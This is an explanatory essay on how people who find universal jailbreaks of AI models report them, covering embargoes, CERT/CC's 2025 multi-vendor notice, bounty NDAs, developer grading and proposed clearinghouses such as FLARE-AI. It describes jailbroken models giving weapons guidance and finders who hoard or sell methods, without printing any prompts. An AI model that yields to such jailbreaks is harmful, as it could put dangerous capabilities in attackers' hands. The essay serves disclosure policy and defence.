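A person who finds a universal jailbreak has to decide whom to tell. The developer needs the details to fix it, and other developers' models may have the same weakness. Customers and governments may want to know, but publishing the method would help attackers. Security researchers worked out a compromise for software flaws decades ago, and people now disagree about how much of it suits jailbreaks.

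### How finders disclose software flaws

In coordinated disclosure, a person who finds a flaw first reports it privately to the company that makes the software. Both sides keep it secret for a limited time, called an embargo, while the company prepares a fix. The finder can publish once the fix is out or the embargo ends. The deadline gives the company a reason to act, and users learn from the publication why they should install the update.

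Embargoes have typically lasted a few months, but they are getting shorter as AI makes flaws easier to find. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cut the company's own window from 90 days to 30 for high- and critical-severity flaws, and to 45 for others. A shorter embargo leaves less time for an attacker to find the same flaw. Suppose other people would find it independently once every 100 days on average, at a constant rate. The chance that someone does so within *T* days is then:

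P(rediscovery) = 1 − e^(−T/100)

This is 26% for 30 days and 59% for 90. The disadvantage of a short embargo is that some fixes won't be ready. *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'* (Matthews, 2026) reports on flaws that the firm Alt Security found in software built on an Anthropic standard for connecting AI assistants to other systems. Companies had released fixes for the five flaws Alt Security had made public, but many of the dozens it had reported privately still had no fix.

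When a flaw affects several companies, it can be reported to a coordinator such as CERT/CC, which has done this work at Carnegie Mellon University since 1988. CERT/CC arranges fixes with the affected companies and publishes a notice afterwards, so no single company can suppress the finding.

### What is different about a jailbreak

It is harder to decide when to end an embargo on a jailbreak than on a software flaw, because it is harder to tell when a jailbreak is fixed. A programmer can often correct a software flaw by changing particular lines of code, but a jailbreak exploits behaviour that the model learned in training. Even after developers retrain a classifier to catch the reported prompt, it may miss variants.

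Users of a closed model don't have to install anything once a fix is ready, so an embargo on publishing a jailbreak doesn't need to allow time for that. An embargo achieves less for an open-weight model, because it only delays publication of a weakness that will remain in every downloaded copy.

The evidence is also more dangerous. A researcher can usually prove a software flaw with a harmless demonstration, but the proof of a biological jailbreak is a set of detailed answers about biological weapons. Those answers stay dangerous after the developer has blocked the method. In some cases, the evidence is illegal. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues note in *FLARE-AI* (2026) that possessing child sexual abuse material can be a crime even if a model generated it, and that few reporting systems tell researchers what to do about this.

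A jailbreak often affects several companies at once. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) handled two such cases in 2025, including the Inception jailbreak. CERT/CC's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) records that it notified Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Mistral and OpenAI on 6 March, Meta on 18 March and X on 8 April, then published on 25 April. The first five companies had 50 days' notice, and X had 17. The notice outlined how both methods worked and reported that vendors had changed their services to block them, but its vendor records contain a statement only from DeepSeek, which called the finding a traditional jailbreak rather than a flaw in the system's architecture. The process therefore warned competitors together but gave outsiders little evidence of what each one had fixed.

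A later dispute suggests that a fix may not have lasted. iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026) relays the account of a researcher who worked with CERT staff and found seven jailbreaks, two of which affected Claude. He says Anthropic marked his reports "resolved". He retried one, apparently the same Inception jailbreak, a few days before the company's stock market debut in November 2026. He says that identical prompts still worked and that Anthropic did not answer his emails.

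This is one researcher's account, and it does not show that Claude gave useful help with a weapon. But if the account is right, a report marked "resolved" is poor evidence that the method no longer works. Rerunning the original prompts after each update would be an easy way to check.

### Where a finder can report a jailbreak

In August 2026, Gleave and Rich Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the AI safety nonprofit MATS, argued that the reporting system for jailbreaks was broken. They found that, of the leading developers, only OpenAI and Anthropic offered a concrete way to report them. Both companies' bounties for weapons-related jailbreaks require a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), a contract to keep information secret.

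| Developer | Where a jailbreak report can go | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, biological threats | Bounty, by application | NDA, which still applies after a fix |
| Anthropic, cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 | Open HackerOne programme | No NDA or payment, and publication once the timing is agreed |
| OpenAI, biological threats | Bounty, by application | NDA covering prompts, answers, findings and communications |
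| Google DeepMind | Feedback and legal complaint forms in the product | No promise of action |
| SpaceXAI, formerly xAI | A safety email address | Model issues excluded from the bounty |
| Meta | No dedicated route | Jailbreaks excluded from vulnerability reporting |

The cyber programme is the closest to ordinary coordinated disclosure. Anyone can submit a report and send the same jailbreak to other affected companies. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think Anthropic made the programme more open because of pressure after the US government restricted Fable 5, not because cyber jailbreaks are less severe. That is plausible, but the danger of answers about biology gives Anthropic at least some reason to treat biology and cyber differently.

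The two authors also say that a researcher outside a bounty program has no safe way to report a CBRN jailbreak directly to a developer. This claim may be too strong for Anthropic, which asks for reports of universal jailbreaks about biological threats through its public vulnerability form.

Finding the right channel is difficult even for specialists. Longpre and colleagues found that many of the AI researchers they spoke to did not know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels. They also compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws, run by developers, security organisations and incident databases. Only three accepted anonymous reports. One form had seven fields and another had 53. Google's bug bounty covered three of the four kinds of prompt attack that Google defines, and reports of harmful content had to be sent elsewhere.

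### Secrecy without an end date

The bounties differ from coordinated disclosure mainly in that their secrecy never expires. Anthropic lets participants in its biological bounty say that the programme exists and that they are in it. They need the company's express consent to discuss a jailbreak, even a resolved one, with anyone outside. They also may not reveal the test questions, how the classifiers work or which models they tested. Anthropic may indefinitely use, share or publish everything they submit.

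Anthropic's terms for ordinary security flaws are more generous. The company says it fully supports researchers' right to publish their findings on these flaws, and asks them to coordinate the timing. But they are still supposed to wait for its written confirmation before telling anyone, which leaves the timing largely to Anthropic. An embargo with a fixed date would end even if the company never replied.

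Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that early publication could cause serious harm, but think the agreements protect developers' reputations more than they protect the public. They are especially worried about jailbreaks that work on several companies' models, because the agreements don't clearly allow someone who finds one to warn the other companies. Those companies could then be left unaware of a method they need to block.

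There is a good case for keeping test questions and harmful answers secret permanently. Attackers could develop variants of a published method, so a full prompt may need to stay secret longer than the details of most software flaws. These reasons don't justify hiding that a jailbreak existed, how many test questions it got the model to answer, or how long the developer took to fix it.

NDAs also discourage some people from taking part. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote critical comments from the technology forum Hacker News about OpenAI's GPT-5.5 bounty, including one from a user who was interested but thought an NDA was "a lot to ask". A few forum comments can't show how many skilled testers stayed away. Developers could measure this better by offering the same test with and without a permanent NDA and comparing who applies.

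### Developers grade the reports themselves

Anthropic decides by its "sole criteria and discretion" whether a biological jailbreak reveals enough to earn a reward, and sets the amount with an internal rubric. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that developers have an incentive to understate how severe a jailbreak is, because developers like to advertise that their models withstood outside testing.

Developers sometimes choose to publish results that make them look bad, as Anthropic did after its 2025 demonstration and OpenAI did with AISI's findings on GPT-5.6. But a bounty participant whose report is rejected cannot show it to an independent expert without permission, so the NDA makes the developer's grading harder to check.

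Anthropic's draft severity scale makes the grading of cyber jailbreaks more open, but its discoverability score could encourage researchers to publish them. Keeping a jailbreak confidential lowers that score, so a researcher who does so may get a lower severity rating, and perhaps a slower fix, than one who publishes. Developers could avoid this by basing rewards on what the jailbreak unlocks and leaving discoverability out.

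### Why some companies don't take jailbreak reports

Google has said a disclosure programme is the wrong way to handle jailbreaks because fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". It relies instead on feedback tools in its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks given only a few examples.

Google is right that nobody knows how to remove the underlying weakness quickly, but developers can often block a particular technique within weeks, as Anthropic did with the one Amazon reported. A report can help them do this while the longer work continues, so Google's argument is a better explanation of why fixes are incomplete than a reason not to accept reports.

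Google's feedback tools are also a poor substitute. When Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried them, they could mark an answer as unsafe or report it as unlawful, but could not explain the method that produced it. Marking an answer as unsafe brought no acknowledgement, and the option to report it as unlawful came with a warning that Google might take no action. Someone reviewing a single flagged answer could easily miss that the same method worked on many other requests.

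SpaceXAI at least provides an email address. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper used it to report a universal jailbreak, attaching screenshots that included redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. The company may have acted without telling him, and one report isn't enough to show how it handles others. But without a real reply, the person who found a jailbreak can't tell whether it is safe to publish.

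The two authors suggest that fear of lawsuits may contribute to such silence, because a written record that a developer knew about a danger could help someone prove negligence. They point out that in April 2026 OpenAI testified in favour of a bill to limit developers' liability for mass harm, but later withdrew its support. The testimony shows that OpenAI was concerned about liability, but it is not evidence that any company ignored a report for that reason.

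### Finders who stay outside the channels

Some people announce a jailbreak without releasing it. In July 2026, the jailbreaker known as Pliny said he was withholding a method that worked across models. Withholding a method keeps others from copying it, but developers can't reproduce or block it unless the finder tells them privately, and someone else may discover it in the meantime. Outsiders can't check how many requests it works on, so the announcement is weak evidence that the method is universal.

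The Star's *Why AI safety controls are not very effective* (2026) reports that other finders keep new jailbreaks secret so that they can use them before AI companies close the loopholes. Better reporting terms probably won't change their minds, but might encourage reports from people who want credit, payment or an answer.

Anthropic has warned that without legitimate, well-paid channels, someone who finds a jailbreak might sell it on the black market. Frustrated researchers may also publish everything they have found. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say this can happen when a company threatens researchers or breaks its commitments to them, and they cite an independent researcher who publicly released six Microsoft vulnerabilities.

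### Proposed changes and their progress

The simplest proposal is to narrow the NDAs. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would keep full prompts and harmful answers confidential but let finders describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period. Finders could also tell governments and any other developer whose models were affected. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also want developers to publish their grading rubrics in enough detail for an expert to apply them, and to let finders appeal to an independent assessor. If a company overruled the assessor, its leaders would have to approve the decision and count it in published statistics.

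Anthropic has already published its draft cyber rubric, and both companies' biology bounties now run all year. The larger remaining problem is the agreements for those bounties. Anthropic could address it by extending the terms of its cyber programme to biological jailbreaks, with an exception for the answers.

Developers could also warn each other. The Frontier Model Forum has arranged an information-sharing agreement among its members, which include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the members to reveal how much they use it. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share flaw reports with competitors, so a jailbreak reported to one member may not reach the others despite the agreement.

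A more ambitious idea is a clearinghouse, an independent organisation that would receive reports, grade them and notify every affected developer under one embargo. It would later help finders publish, pay them from a fund financed by developers, and release statistics on how long fixes took. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025), based on a paper with 34 authors, had already called for shared reporting infrastructure and legal protections. Myers reported that the team was discussing a pilot of a similar body, a Disclosure Coordination Center.

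The most concrete result so far is FLARE-AI, an open-source reporting tool launched in July 2026. The finder first says whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone malicious could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it does involve such material, the tool directs the finder to the proper authorities and does not accept the material. Otherwise it asks for at least six pieces of information, with up to 30 fields for people who want to give more. It then produces a report that other organisations' software can read, and suggests where to send it.

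This could save a lot of work, since Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) estimate in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that reporting one flaw to a dozen organisations could take a day or more. At launch, however, FLARE-AI was a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organisations. Its designers had tested prototypes with security researchers but had not yet measured whether it led to more reports or faster fixes.

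One destination for FLARE-AI reports is VINCE, the system CERT/CC uses to coordinate responses to software flaws. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* explains that CERT/CC specialists review each report and, if it warrants action, arrange disclosure with the affected companies. They can also publish a notice or give the flaw a standard identification number. CERT/CC can't make a developer respond, as its 2025 notice illustrates. FLARE-AI also doesn't provide the common grading or payments that a full clearinghouse would.

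Longpre and colleagues warn that a central collection of unfixed flaws would attract attackers. FLARE-AI reduces this risk by not storing reports centrally and by letting finders choose the recipients. But each recipient keeps its own copy, so sending a universal jailbreak to dozens of organisations gives attackers more places to steal it from. For the most dangerous biological methods, it would be safer to send the full prompt only to affected developers and give everyone else a summary.

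Other new systems cover related problems. The White House (2026) launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that collects and prioritises software vulnerabilities, and The Record reports that it is housed in the Treasury Department. The announcement does not mention jailbreaks. *Open Secure AI Alliance Proposes SAFE Framework for AI Security Incidents* (Mboizi, 2026) describes a draft system from Nvidia and its partners for sharing findings after security breaches that involve AI agents, but a researcher who reports a jailbreak before anyone has misused it needs a process that starts earlier.

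Governments might also want notice of serious jailbreaks, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose that the clearinghouse notify them at the same time as the developers. In the Fable 5 dispute, officials acted while they and Anthropic still disagreed about how serious Amazon's result was, which is a reason to grade a finding's severity before sending notice. An independent assessment sent with the notice would have given both sides a common starting point, although an urgent case might leave time for only a provisional one.
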